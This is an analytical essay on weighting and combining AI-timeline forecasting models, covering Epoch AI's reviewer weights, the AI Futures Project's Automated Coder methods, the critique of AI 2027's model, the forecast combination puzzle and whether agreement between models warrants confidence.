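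But lowering the model's weight would have been the wrong response. Cutting the weight on biological anchors from 0.50 to 0.25 in Epoch AI's mixture, and sharing the removed weight among the other models in proportion to their weights, lowers the chance of arrival by 2050 from 29% to 20%, whereas faster algorithmic progress should have raised it. Alexander quotes a more useful criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who said the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities that should have had distributions. Fixing that means changing the model itself, because changing its weight would not widen its distribution.

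### Three ways to forecast the Automated Coder

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave weights to three methods, based on coding uplift, revenue and time horizon. Their weights show how reasons can support a ranking. A reader commenting on the project's work quotes the model's website as giving uplift a weight of 49.9% in Kokotajlo's forecast.

The case for preferring uplift was partly that its target level is clearer, and we can test that without waiting for an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project describes a simple version of the method, in which uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. If uplift is U now, must reach V, and has a doubling time of D months, the wait is

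D × log₂[(V − 1)/(U − 1)]

With Kokotajlo's medians of U = 2, V = 20 and D = 5, the wait from August 2026 is about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, based on surveys of Anthropic's employees | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |
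| Present uplift of 4, from an April 2026 survey at Anthropic | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, the bottom of that range | April 2030 |

Estimates of present uplift differ widely, and METR thinks its own were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Even so, the dates they imply span less than three years, while the disputed time horizon parameter that METR singled out could move the date by 21 years. This is a good reason to give uplift more weight than time horizon, but it supports a weight of 40% or 70% as well as it supports 49.9%. The comparison also assumes that uplift grows exponentially.

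Other objections concern what the methods measure. One reader of the August forecasts doubted that faster programmers are evidence of AI that can work without programmers. The reply was that the transition will be continuous, with AI taking over a growing share of the work. Other readers distrusted revenue as a measure, because sales can grow without any improvement in capability, and competition can keep prices low even when capability improves. The AI Futures Project shares some of these doubts and notes that revenue also depends on companies' margins and on how much computing power they devote to serving customers.

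The three methods happened to give similar dates, so the weights made little difference to the median. The August weights summed to 1, which left none for methods that nobody had yet added, and they were soon out of date. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a stronger milestone using mostly different methods, including extrapolations of AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) and of the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated.

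### What a reviewer can check without outcomes

The most detailed public review of a timeline model was of the one behind AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The model used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat stronger than the Automated Coder, would arrive. One method extended the trend in time horizon. The other extrapolated a benchmark and then estimated how long it would take to close the remaining gaps between benchmark tasks and real work.

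titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the assumptions and code of this model. titotal is a computational physicist and claims no special expertise in AI, but the model was only about 300 lines long. The critique argued that the case for faster-than-exponential growth in time horizon was conceptually flawed, that the supposedly exponential alternative wasn't exponential, and that the model left out important variables.

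The growth curve shows how much a reviewer can learn from arithmetic. In the faster-than-exponential version, each doubling of time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

which never exceeds 10T. With a first doubling of 5 months, time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting value. Suppose the target is 167 hours, about a month of work. Starting from one hour, AI gets there in 27 months. Starting from 3.5 seconds, about a thousandth of that, it takes 42 months. With a constant doubling time of 5 months, the same difference in starting ability changes the wait from 37 months to 87. A modeller may have good reasons to expect acceleration, but a forecast that depends so little on how capable AI is today needs a strong argument for the shape of the curve.

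Running the same curve backwards gives a hindcast in which the previous ten doublings took nearly eight years, and the earliest of them more than 14 months. A reviewer can compare this with the measured time horizons of older systems. A mismatch would rule out the claim that one curve describes both past and future, although a modeller could still argue that acceleration began only recently. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a response to titotal, attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model has to match past data, and describes titotal as too strict in several places.

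Competent readers can miss such problems. *The practical value of flawed models*, another response, reports that its author had experimented with the simulation code before the critique appeared. He distrusted the growth curve enough to set the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero, but he hadn't noticed how strange the curve was, or several of the other problems that titotal found. Someone who only reads a summary of each model before weighting it will probably notice even fewer of them.

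Lifland had already released a revised version when the critique came out. titotal said the revision addressed some of the objections but not most of them. Lifland defended the model as imperfect but the "least bad" one available. He argued that publishing it showed readers where the forecast came from and gave others something to criticise and improve. titotal wanted a model to have either a strong conceptual justification or validation against existing data before anyone based decisions on it.

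These positions are compatible if they are about different questions. Lifland defended the model by ranking it above its rivals, and if he was right, it deserved more weight than they did. titotal's standard is about whether any of the models is good enough to use. Weights that sum to 1 can reflect only the ranking, because the least bad of five poor models still gets the largest share.

Finding a flaw also doesn't show which way the forecast is wrong. The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025 with one that put full coding automation about three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. By that estimate, the older and cruder work had been closer on how much AI would speed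 up research.

### Choosing weights to get a preferred date

Someone who already believes in a date can choose weights that produce it. If the mixture contains only biological anchors and semi-informative priors, a weight of w on biological anchors gives a 2050 probability of 11% plus 36w percentage points. A weight of 0.25 gives 20%, and 0.81 gives 40%. Both weights are within the range Epoch AI's reviewers gave, so nobody could recognise a biased weight by its size.

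Some evidence suggests that forecasters can choose a date before they build a model. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that the scenario's date was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The team did the timelines forecast later, mainly to explain its reasoning. Kokotajlo's median had moved somewhat later by publication, but moving the scenario to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The model therefore didn't determine the date, though this doesn't make the forecast dishonest.

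A reader made a similar charge against biological anchors in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. The reader argued that social pressure had largely settled the answer, so if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, some other parameter would have changed to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom because she had used the only suitable study available, and that looking into the details had made him doubt the charge. The reader answered that other reasonable choices had existed, since Cotra's later update shortened her timeline through about five changes, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress. Those choices left room for bias but don't show that it occurred, and the reader conceded that the charge is hard to test.

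The obvious safeguard is to choose the inputs before seeing the result. The AI Futures Project says that its forecasters tried to do this in August but might still have subconsciously favoured their existing views. It also admits that Lifland saw the simplified uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters. Kokotajlo says he guessed the parameters without working out the answer in his head. But when a model has three inputs, an experienced forecaster can easily tell which choices bring the date forward without running it.

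This safeguard is even weaker for weights on published models. Epoch AI's reviewers almost certainly knew that biological anchors gave earlier dates than semi-informative priors. An organiser could hide the dates by asking people who haven't read the models to rate each assumption separately, but those people would know less about the subject. Written reasons also help, because they let others check whether a reviewer applies the same standard to every model. For example, a reviewer who marks down the emulation model for its failed projections of computing power should also mark down any other model whose projections failed.

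### Reviewers who think alike

Averaging removes errors that differ between reviewers and keeps the ones they share. If n reviewers have equally large errors and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the average is as accurate as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent reviewers. With eight reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. Even a thousand reviewers with that correlation would be worth only about two independent ones.

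Nobody can measure ρ without knowing the right weights, but there are reasons to think it is well above zero. The eight reviewers worked for Epoch AI, which studies trends in computing power and algorithms, the main inputs to biological anchors. They may know better than most people how much these inputs matter, or they may overrate what they study. Economic historians might have given phase transitions a weight above 0.16.

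A reviewer's weights on different sources can also reflect one underlying opinion. Epoch AI noticed that people who favoured biological anchors also tended to give more weight to Cotra's personal forecast. The correlation across the eight reviewers is about 0.6. Some correlation is reasonable, since Cotra derived her forecast from the same model, but it means the weights on her forecast can't be counted as eight new opinions.

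Forecasters also defer to each other. Lifland and colleagues explain that the survey evidence suggested an uplift doubling time of about 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thought it was longer than the survey suggested. If all three then report about 5 months, a reader may count one opinion several times. But forecasters who work together can still disagree. The three forecasters shared a model and discussed the same evidence, yet their August medians were more than two years apart.

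Recruiting reviewers from different fields would lower the correlation between their judgements, and having them write down their reasons would show where their opinions overlap. Panels that weight models of earthquake hazard have to document their reasons for a similar purpose. Neither remedy reveals an error that every field shares.

### No penalty for being wrong

A reviewer who gives a timeline model too much weight may never find out, and faces no penalty for the mistake. Without outcomes to check against, reviewers tend to judge their earlier choices by current opinion, which can change quickly.

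Lifland's own adjustment shows the problem. The AI 2027 model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, but Lifland chose 2030 to allow for unknown errors in the model. In August 2026 he wrote in the AI Futures Project's update that he was glad he had, because 2030 now looked more accurate. By November he and his co-authors expected an even stronger milestone in 2027. On that view the model's date was already too late, and his adjustment had moved it further off. No superhuman coder existed in either month, so neither judgement could be checked against the actual date.

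In 2021, the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring as a way to penalise poor forecasts on questions that may never have a known answer. Each forecaster predicts the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters and is scored on how close that prediction is. If forecasters expect the other group to be accurate and honest, their best guess at its answer should be close to their best guess at the truth. On questions with known answers, Karger and colleagues found that forecasters scored this way did about as well as those scored on the outcomes.

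Researchers could apply the method directly to weights. Two panels would study the same models, and each member would predict the other panel's median weight for every model. This would penalize careless answers, as well as a personal attachment to one model if the other panel didn't share it.

Reciprocal scoring would also penalize anyone who was right when most people were wrong. Suppose Epoch AI's eight reviewers had been the other panel, and the penalty was the squared distance from their median weight on biological anchors, which was 0.475. A forecaster who believed the right weight was 0.14, as reviewer 5 did, would lose 0.335², or about 0.11, by reporting it, and nothing by reporting 0.475. The penalty would be the same even if biological anchors deserved no weight at all. Reciprocal scoring relies on the other panel knowing something about the truth, and on AI timelines both panels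 would have read the same few reports.

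## When are equal weights the better choice?

If nobody can check whether a reviewer's weights are right, an obvious fallback is to give each of the K models the same weight, 1/K. People defend this choice in two ways. Some argue that we should treat the models alike because we have no reason to prefer any of them. Others argue that weights estimated from past performance contain errors, and that these errors can make the combined forecast less accurate than a simple average. This second argument doesn't require the models to be equally plausible. Economists have tested it for decades, but only on forecasts whose outcomes they later learned.

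### Ignorance gives more than one answer

The argument from ignorance relies on the principle of indifference, which is that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for a die because everyone agrees on how to count the faces, but it gives conflicting answers when there are several natural ways to list the possibilities.

Suppose we know only that some technology's doubling time is between one and five years. If we treat every doubling time in that range as equally likely, there is a 25% chance that it is under two years. The same range can be expressed as 0.2 to 1 doublings a year. If we instead treat every rate in that range as equally likely, the chance of a doubling time under two years is 62.5%, although we know no more than before.

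Timeline models raise the same problem. Equal weights on the five models from 2023 give a chance of arrival by 2050 of

(47 + 11 + 8 + 25 + 8)/5 = 19.8%

But Epoch AI also sorts these models into two groups. Biological anchors and whole brain emulation take an inside view, and the other three take an outside view. Someone with no opinion about which view is better could give each group half the weight and divide it equally within the group:

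½ × (47 + 25)/2 + ½ × (11 + 8 + 8)/3 = 22.5%

Other ways of counting are just as easy to defend. The table's third row groups the models by what they forecast. The last row counts Cotra's six anchors as separate models, on the assumption that together they still give her published probabilities.

| Way of counting | Arrival by 2050 | Arrival by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Five models | 19.8% | 44.4% |
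| Inside view and outside view | 22.5% | 50.8% |
| AI itself, brain emulation, and a shift in economic growth | 18.3% | 48.9% |
| Six anchors and four other models | 33.4% | 61.2% |

The principle of indifference doesn't determine which row to use. Epoch AI describes its staff as split between people who weighted the two views equally and people who favoured the inside view. Two of the eight reviewers put exactly 0.50 on the inside-view models, but their weights imply a 28% chance of arrival by 2050, because they gave nearly all of that 0.50 to biological anchors.

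Choosing which models to include is also a weighting decision, since an omitted model gets a weight of zero. Epoch AI included only work that was explained in some detail and easy to summarise as probabilities. It left out David Roodman's *Modelling the Human Trajectory*, an influential study of long-run economic growth, because the study had no explicit AI forecast. Adding any sixth model would put the equal-weight figure for 2050 between 16.5% and 33.2%, depending on the probability that model gave. The AI Futures Project has revised its model repeatedly, so weighting every published version equally would give one small team several shares of the total weight.

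Anyone who has read the models knows something about how accurate they are. The emulation model's projections of computing power failed, for example, and Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low. A more realistic defence of equal weights than ignorance is that we have reasons to prefer some models but can't reliably turn those reasons into numbers. This defence concerns errors in the weights, which are the subject of the statistical argument.

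### The forecast combination puzzle

In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger worked out which weights minimise the mean squared error of a combination of two forecasts. The best combination beats both forecasts unless one of them is already the best possible, in which case the other gets no weight (Wallis 2011, *Combining Forecasts*). In theory these weights can't do worse than equal weights, because equal weights are one of the options, but they often do worse when estimated from data. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle.

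The name comes from Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They forecast economic growth with quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, using up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and, on average, did worse than a simple forecast from past growth alone. Combinations often did better than that simple forecast. The most successful combinations, including the plain average, reacted least to each forecast's recent performance.

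*Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) shows how estimated weights lose their advantage on new data. Elliott took forecasts of US economic growth from a long-running survey of professional forecasters and formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters who had at least 15 quarters in common. For each group, he estimated the best weights on the first two thirds of the quarters and tested them on the rest. The estimated weights necessarily beat the plain average on the quarters used to estimate them, but the plain average won on the later quarters in 64% of the groups. The groups share many forecasters and quarters, so they provide much less evidence than 9,015 independent trials would.

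Elections are a closer parallel to AI timelines because they supply so few outcomes. Some political scientists combine election forecasts using ensemble Bayesian model averaging, which produces something close to a weighted average. Each model's weight depends on its performance in a validation period (*Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging*). Graefe, Küchenhoff and colleagues (2015) compared this method with the plain average in *Limitations of Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging for forecasting social science problems*. In economic forecasting, the plain average was more accurate in four of five studies, and the Bayesian method's error was 5% higher on average. For US presidential elections, its error was 33% higher.

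In *Calibrating ensemble forecasting models with sparse data in the social sciences*, Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward (2015) write that the standard version of ensemble Bayesian model averaging performs well with many observations, few models and little missing data, but that social science data generally don't meet these conditions.

For forecasters with little historical data, *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues of more than fifty years of research, recommends either the plain average, which weights all models equally, or weights that ignore the correlations between the models' errors. It reports that the plain average has repeatedly outperformed more complicated schemes. Equal weights don't always win, though. When Timmermann, Genre and colleagues tried many ways of combining forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, few beat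 the plain average for economic growth or unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

### Why estimated weights can lose

The two-model case shows where the loss comes from. Let s₁ and s₂ be the typical sizes of the two models' errors, r the correlation between the errors, and w₁ the weight on model 1. If neither model is biased, the combined forecast has a mean squared error of

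w₁²s₁² + (1 − w₁)²s₂² + 2w₁(1 − w₁) r s₁s₂

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

w₁ = (s₂² − r s₁s₂)/(s₁² + s₂² − 2 r s₁s₂)

When the errors are equally large, the formula gives each model half the weight, however correlated the errors are. The next table uses errors of 10 and 12, so model 1 is somewhat better. The last column shows roughly how many past forecasts are needed before we can expect estimated weights to beat equal ones.

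| Correlation of errors | Best weight on model 1 | Mean squared error, equal weights | Mean squared error, best weights | Past forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 61 | 59 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 91 | 87 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 109 | 100 | 11 |

Even someone who knows s₁, s₂ and r exactly gains little over equal weights. At a correlation of 0.8, the best weights cut the mean squared error only from 109 to about 100, and giving model 1 all the weight would do almost as well.

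The best weight is also very sensitive to the correlation, which is hard to estimate. If r is 0.9 instead of 0.8, the best weight on model 1 rises from 0.92 to 1.29, so model 2 gets a weight of −0.29. Economists sometimes allow negative weights on point forecasts, but in a mixture of probability distributions they can produce negative probabilities. If we ignore the correlation, model 1 gets a weight of 0.59 in every row. This weight is much more stable and still achieves part of the gain.

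The last column of the table uses Elliott's approximation that estimating weights for m forecasts from T past outcomes adds roughly a fraction (m − 1)/T to the mean squared error. With two models and a correlation of 0.5, the best weights give an error about 3.9 points lower than equal weights do, but estimating them adds about 87/T points, so the gain and the added error cancel when T is about 22.

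Elliott also calculated how much worse equal weights can do than the best weights when all the forecasts have equally large errors and neither the correlations between errors nor the weights are negative. Equal weights then raise the mean squared error by at most 11% with three forecasts and 25% with four. The worst case arises when two forecasts have uncorrelated errors and the others add nothing useful to them. Even then, with three forecasts, it takes about 18 past outcomes for estimated weights to beat equal weights. Elliott's survey data were far from this worst case. Of 1,229 pairs of forecasters, only one had negatively correlated errors, and few had correlations below 0.4.

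Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to this estimation error. They base this on simulations and a reanalysis of results from Stock and Watson's *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?* (2003). They also found that the plain average's advantage in those results was too small to matter in practice. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), estimated weights can even be further from the best weights than equal weights are.

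*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows how estimating weights can make a combined forecast worse. Combining unbiased forecasts with fixed weights gives an unbiased forecast. Estimated weights vary with the data used to estimate them, which adds variance to the combined forecast even when the weights are right on average. If the weights and the forecasts come from the same data, the combined forecast can also be biased.

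They then simulated a million short histories and used 30 observations from each to estimate the weight on one of two forecasts. Compared with equal weights, estimating the best weight generally raised the error variance by 3–4% when the forecasts were about equally good, and lowered it by up to about 15% when one was much better. Weights that ignored the correlation barely raised the variance in most cases where the forecasts were about equally good, and achieved nearly all of the largest reduction where one was much better.

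If the process being forecast changes, weights that suited the past may not suit the future. Hendry and Clements (2004), in *Pooling of forecasts*, show that an equally weighted average may then beat estimated weights. AI speeding up AI research would be a change of this kind.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a rival explanation of the puzzle. It argues that estimating the weights adds almost no variability to the usual comparison between combinations. Most of the variability comes from estimating the models themselves, and it can hide large differences between sets of weights. On this account, a study may find no advantage for estimated weights simply because it could not detect one. That weakens the claim that equal weights are better, but someone with few outcomes still can't tell which unequal weights would improve on equal weights.

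### Applying the evidence to timeline models

For arrival dates, T is zero, so we can't estimate weights from a track record. The alternative to equal weights is a reviewer's judgement, which the economic studies didn't test. In the two-model formula, the mean squared error rises with the square of the distance from the best weight, so a reviewer's weight beats equal weights only if it is closer to the best weight than 0.5 is.

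If the two models again have errors of 10 and 12, with a correlation of 0.5, equal weights give a mean squared error of 91. A reviewer who correctly thinks model 1 is better and raises its weight to 0.6 lowers the mean squared error to 87.8. A reviewer who wrongly favours model 2 and lowers model 1's weight to 0.4 raises it to 96.6. Because the wrong choice raises the error by more than the right choice lowers it, a reviewer has to identify the better model about 64% of the time to match equal weights on average. Nobody knows whether reviewers of timeline models can do that.

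The economic evidence also comes from serious candidates of similar quality. Elliott's forecasters had errors of similar size, and he suggests this is partly because poor forecasters tend to leave the survey. No such process has removed bad timeline models, and the models' errors can't all be similar. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, the biological anchors median will have been 22 years too late, the emulation model's 34 years, and the insights-based model's more than 970 years. Unequal weights would help most when the differences are this large, if we knew which model was better.

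Most of the evidence on the puzzle concerns single numbers, such as next quarter's growth rate, whereas timeline models produce probability distributions. According to *Forecast combinations*, equal weights are often hard to beat for distributions too, and weights chosen for the best average log score do worse when there are few past observations. But an equal-weight mixture can be wider than any of the models in it, because its variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means. If two models have means of 2035 and 2055 and each has a standard deviation of 5 years, the mixture has a standard deviation of √(25 + 100), or about 11 years.

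This extra width helps if the individual models are overconfident, as Hobbhahn thought the biological anchors model was. If they are well calibrated, the mixture can be too wide. We can't tell which applies to arrival dates, so equal weights might make the forecast's calibration better or worse.

### Models that should not get an equal share

Equal weighting fails when one model is known to be badly wrong. Suppose two models have errors of 10 and 30, with a correlation of 0.5. Their plain average has a mean squared error of 325, compared with 100 for the better model alone. With a gap this large, we can justify dropping the worse model without estimating the weights precisely.

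Among the five models from 2023, the emulation model is a plausible example because its projections of computing power failed. Equal weighting gives it a weight of 0.20, far more than any of Epoch AI's reviewers gave it, and it then contributes 17.6 of the 44.4 percentage points that the mixture assigns to arrival by 2100. Near-copies of a model cause a different problem, because each copy gets a full share of the weight. Climate scientists who weight every model equally face the same problem.

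A common remedy is to remove the poor forecasts and average the rest. *Forecast combinations* describes a procedure that drops any model that does worse than a simple benchmark and screens out pairs of models whose errors are highly correlated. Elliott tested a related method, which averages whichever subset of the forecasts had the most accurate plain average in the past. It was the least accurate method in 12% of the groups, compared with 59% for estimated weights and 29% for the average of all three forecasts.

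Both procedures choose models by their past errors, so they can't screen models on arrival dates. But reviewers can reject a timeline model for faults that can be found without knowing the outcome, like those titotal found. A repaired model should replace the old version, so equal weighting should not include both the 2020 version of biological anchors and the one with current data.

Screening models is easier than choosing exact weights, because reviewers only have to decide whether each model is good enough to include. But reviewers can still steer the result by choosing which models to exclude. Removing the emulation model lowers the equal-weight probability of arrival by 2100 from 44.4% to 33.5%. Also removing the insights-based and phase transitions models raises the probability of arrival by 2050 to 29%, the same as with the staff's own weights. The standard for inclusion therefore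 needs the same safeguards against bias as the weights.

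## Do models that agree deserve more confidence?

Before anyone knows the outcome, forecasters can also check whether the models agree, as Daniel Kokotajlo did in August 2026. The three methods of forecasting the Automated Coder, based on coding uplift, revenue and time horizon, gave him nearly the same date. A fourth calculation gave a similar one. He estimated that AI was advancing at about 75% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, or in early 2028 if the pace was nearer 60%. He therefore made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's combined output and moved it a month earlier.

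Lifland and colleagues called the agreement between the methods a "somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness, but they remained very uncertain and warned that they might have subconsciously chosen parameters to fit their existing views. If they did, the methods would have agreed whatever the right date was.

If three models give identical distributions, their weighted mixture is that same distribution, no narrower than any one of them. Being more confident because the models agree therefore requires a separate argument.

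### When agreement is evidence

Agreement supports a date only if the methods would probably not have agreed on it if it were wrong. Suppose a method points to 2027–28 with probability 0.6 if the Automated Coder will arrive then, and with probability 0.2 if it won't. One such result has a Bayes factor of 0.6/0.2, or 3. If three such methods err independently and all point to 2027–28, their combined Bayes factor is 0.6³/0.2³, or 27.

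Now suppose there is a probability c that something the methods share, such as the forecaster's prior opinion, decides all three answers at once. The Bayes factor becomes

[0.6c + 0.6³(1 − c)] / [0.2c + 0.2³(1 − c)]

| Probability c of a shared cause | Bayes factor for 2027–28 | Probability of 2027–28, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 63% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 56% |

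Even a one-in-ten chance of a shared cause (c = 0.1) removes most of the advantage of having three methods, and at c = 0.5 their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than the result of one method.

### Robustness analysis

Philosophers of science have argued about this kind of inference since the 1960s, mostly using examples from biology and climate science. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins noted that every model in his field simplified heavily. He proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If the models still give similar results, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one simplification.

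Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, asked why agreement between false models should be evidence of anything. If we know that one of the models is true, whatever they all imply must be true. That argument fails when we know that all of them are false, and their agreement may then come from a framework they share. This is the case for timeline models, since nobody thinks any of them is fully true. Agreement can still show that a result doesn't depend on the assumptions that vary between the models, but the assumptions they share need separate evidence.

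In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker examined whether agreement between climate models makes a prediction likely to be true, justifies a significant increase in confidence in it, or makes the evidence for it more secure. She concluded that agreement between the models of the time could not be shown to do any of these for interesting predictions about future climate.

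The Automated Coder forecasts do badly on the same tests. We could infer that a shared prediction is likely to be true if at least one of the methods probably gets the answer right. To know that, we would need a set of methods built to cover the plausible possibilities, or one with a good record on similar questions. The AI Futures Project instead picked methods for which it could find usable trends, and no Automated Coder forecast has a known outcome yet. The case for more confidence depends on how likely it is that the agreement has a shared cause. The case for security is the most promising of the three, because if time horizon turned out to be a useless measure, uplift and revenue would still support the date. They would not help if the error were in a part of the model that all three methods use.

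The philosopher Corey Dethier argues that what the models agree on also matters. He thinks Parker is generally right, but that agreement can plausibly confirm a hypothesis when the alternatives exclude each other. Agreement is unreliable when the alternatives overlap, as "before 2030" and "before 2028" do. For example, someone who firmly expects an Automated Coder in 2027 might see three models that all give December 2029. The models agree that it will arrive before 2030, but they should make this person less sure of that, because December 2029 is so close to the limit.

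### What the three methods share

The three August methods are different ways of setting one number in the AI Futures Model, the capability at which AI becomes an Automated Coder. Forecasters calibrate the part of the model that combines human programmers with AI ones by choosing this capability, the present uplift, and how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty. One method bases the capability on time horizon, another bases it on revenue, and the third infers it from how fast uplift is growing. The methods share everything else, including the estimate of present uplift, the projections of computing power, and the equations for how AI speeds up research.

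An error in the part the methods share moves all their dates together. Suppose the methods put the Automated Coder 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute away. If effective compute grows by three orders of magnitude a year, the waits are about 16, 17 and 18 months. If it grows by two, they are about 24, 25 and 26 months. The methods agree almost equally well in both cases, so their agreement doesn't help us choose between the growth rates. Halstead noted in August that the model's input series dated from the previous December and that he had since come to expect more spending on computing power.

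That month the modellers also found an error that affected all three methods. The model included no speedup from AI in present progress, which was becoming less accurate and would have made the forecasts too early. They corrected the error after thinking about that assumption, and comparing the methods might never have revealed it.

The methods use different data, which can be misleading in different ways. Employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them, and the tasks used to measure time horizon may be tidier than real work. Such errors are unlikely to all produce the same wrong date, so the agreement justifies some added confidence.

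But the forecasters also had a lot of freedom in turning the data into dates. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they assumed a present rate of five to seven times because they expected a slowdown. Revenue takes 24 months to rise by a factor of 100 at tenfold annual growth, 28 months at sevenfold and 34 months at fivefold. For the time horizon method, the AI Futures Project had cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one in April. With a constant doubling time of five months, that change alone brings the date forward by about eight months. A few reasonable choices like these could make three quite different dates agree.

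The gap of more than two years between the three forecasters' August medians also suggests that judgement had a large influence. Some of the gap comes from adjustments they made outside the model, but if the data had largely determined the dates, we would expect the medians to be closer together.

### How many models is three?

The formula for the effective number of reviewers, n/[1 + (n − 1)r], also works for models, with r as the correlation between any two models' errors. The table applies it to three methods that are each typically wrong by 24 months.

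| Correlation of errors | Effective number of models, out of three | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 20 months |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 22 months |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 24 months |

At a correlation of 0.8, three methods count as about 1.15 independent methods, and a fourth raises that only to 1.18. Adding more methods can never raise the total above 1/r, or 1.25. Kokotajlo's fourth calculation may be even less independent, because it takes the dates in AI 2027, which were close to his own median when the team began writing, and stretches them by the measured pace of progress. The result also depends on how one measures the pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated it at 65% in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which would put the date in late 2027.

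Nobody can measure r, the correlation between the methods' errors, for Automated Coder forecasts, and we can't infer it from close agreement. If two methods each have a typical error of 24 months and the errors are independent, their dates should typically be about 34 months apart. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical gap is 15 months. So when the dates are only a few months apart, either the errors are much smaller than we assumed or the methods share most of them.

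Later events fit the second explanation better. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress far more than their August model had predicted, whichever forecaster's settings they used. If they are right, the August methods agreed on a date that was too late.

If the methods' errors had a correlation of 0.8, combining them would justify a forecast about 7% narrower than a single method's, compared with 42% narrower if the errors were independent. Kokotajlo became only slightly more confident, which was reasonable.

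### Near-copies in a mixture

Near-copies of a model also distort an equally weighted mixture. Adding an exact copy of biological anchors to the five models from 2023 raises that model's total weight from 0.20 to 0.33 and the chance of arrival by 2050 from 19.8% to 24.3%, although the copy adds no evidence about AI. A second copy raises the chance to 27.6%.

The table compares some ways to correct for this. One column adds an exact copy of biological anchors, and the other adds a revised version that gives, say, an 80% chance of arrival by 2050.

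| Treatment of the two versions | Exact copy | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Give each a full share | 24.3% | 29.8% |
| Keep only the newer one | 19.8% | 26.4% |
| Split one share between them | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Count them as 1.11 models (r = 0.8) | 20.4% | 24.0% |

Each correction removes all or most of the effect of an exact copy. The corrections give different answers for a revised version, and the right choice depends on why the versions differ. A version that fixes errors should replace the old one, but if the versions make different guesses about something unknown, splitting one share between them keeps both guesses without giving the family extra weight. Counting the pair as 1.11 models is a compromise for models that overlap without being versions of each other, but it requires a guess at r. Climate scientists have a formula that estimates the overlap between models from the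 similarity of their output.

Bayesian model averaging doesn't correct for duplicate models. Two copies of a model give the data the same probability, so if each starts with the same weight as a rival model, together they always keep twice the weight of a rival that predicts the data equally well. Stacking does correct for duplicates, because adding a copy can't improve the combined predictions, but it needs past outcomes.

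The AI Futures Project avoids double counting by combining its three methods into one forecast. The methods use the same projections of computing power, so listing them as three separate models beside biological anchors would count those projections three times.

### Have independent methods all moved earlier?

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. They say that the consistency of this shift "across independent methods strengthens the signal", and they rate the shift as a highly robust signal.

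| Method | Earlier median or central estimate | Later median or central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) |
| Metaculus forecasters | about 2070 (in 2020) | about 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Compute-based models | around 2050 (in 2020) | around 2030 (with updated data) |

These methods are more independent than the three August ones. Thousands of researchers answered the surveys, and the compute-based estimates moved because measured inputs grew faster than expected. But agreement on direction is weak evidence, because if each method were equally likely to move earlier or later, all three would move earlier one time in eight by chance. The size of the shifts is better evidence, particularly the 37-year shift on Metaculus.

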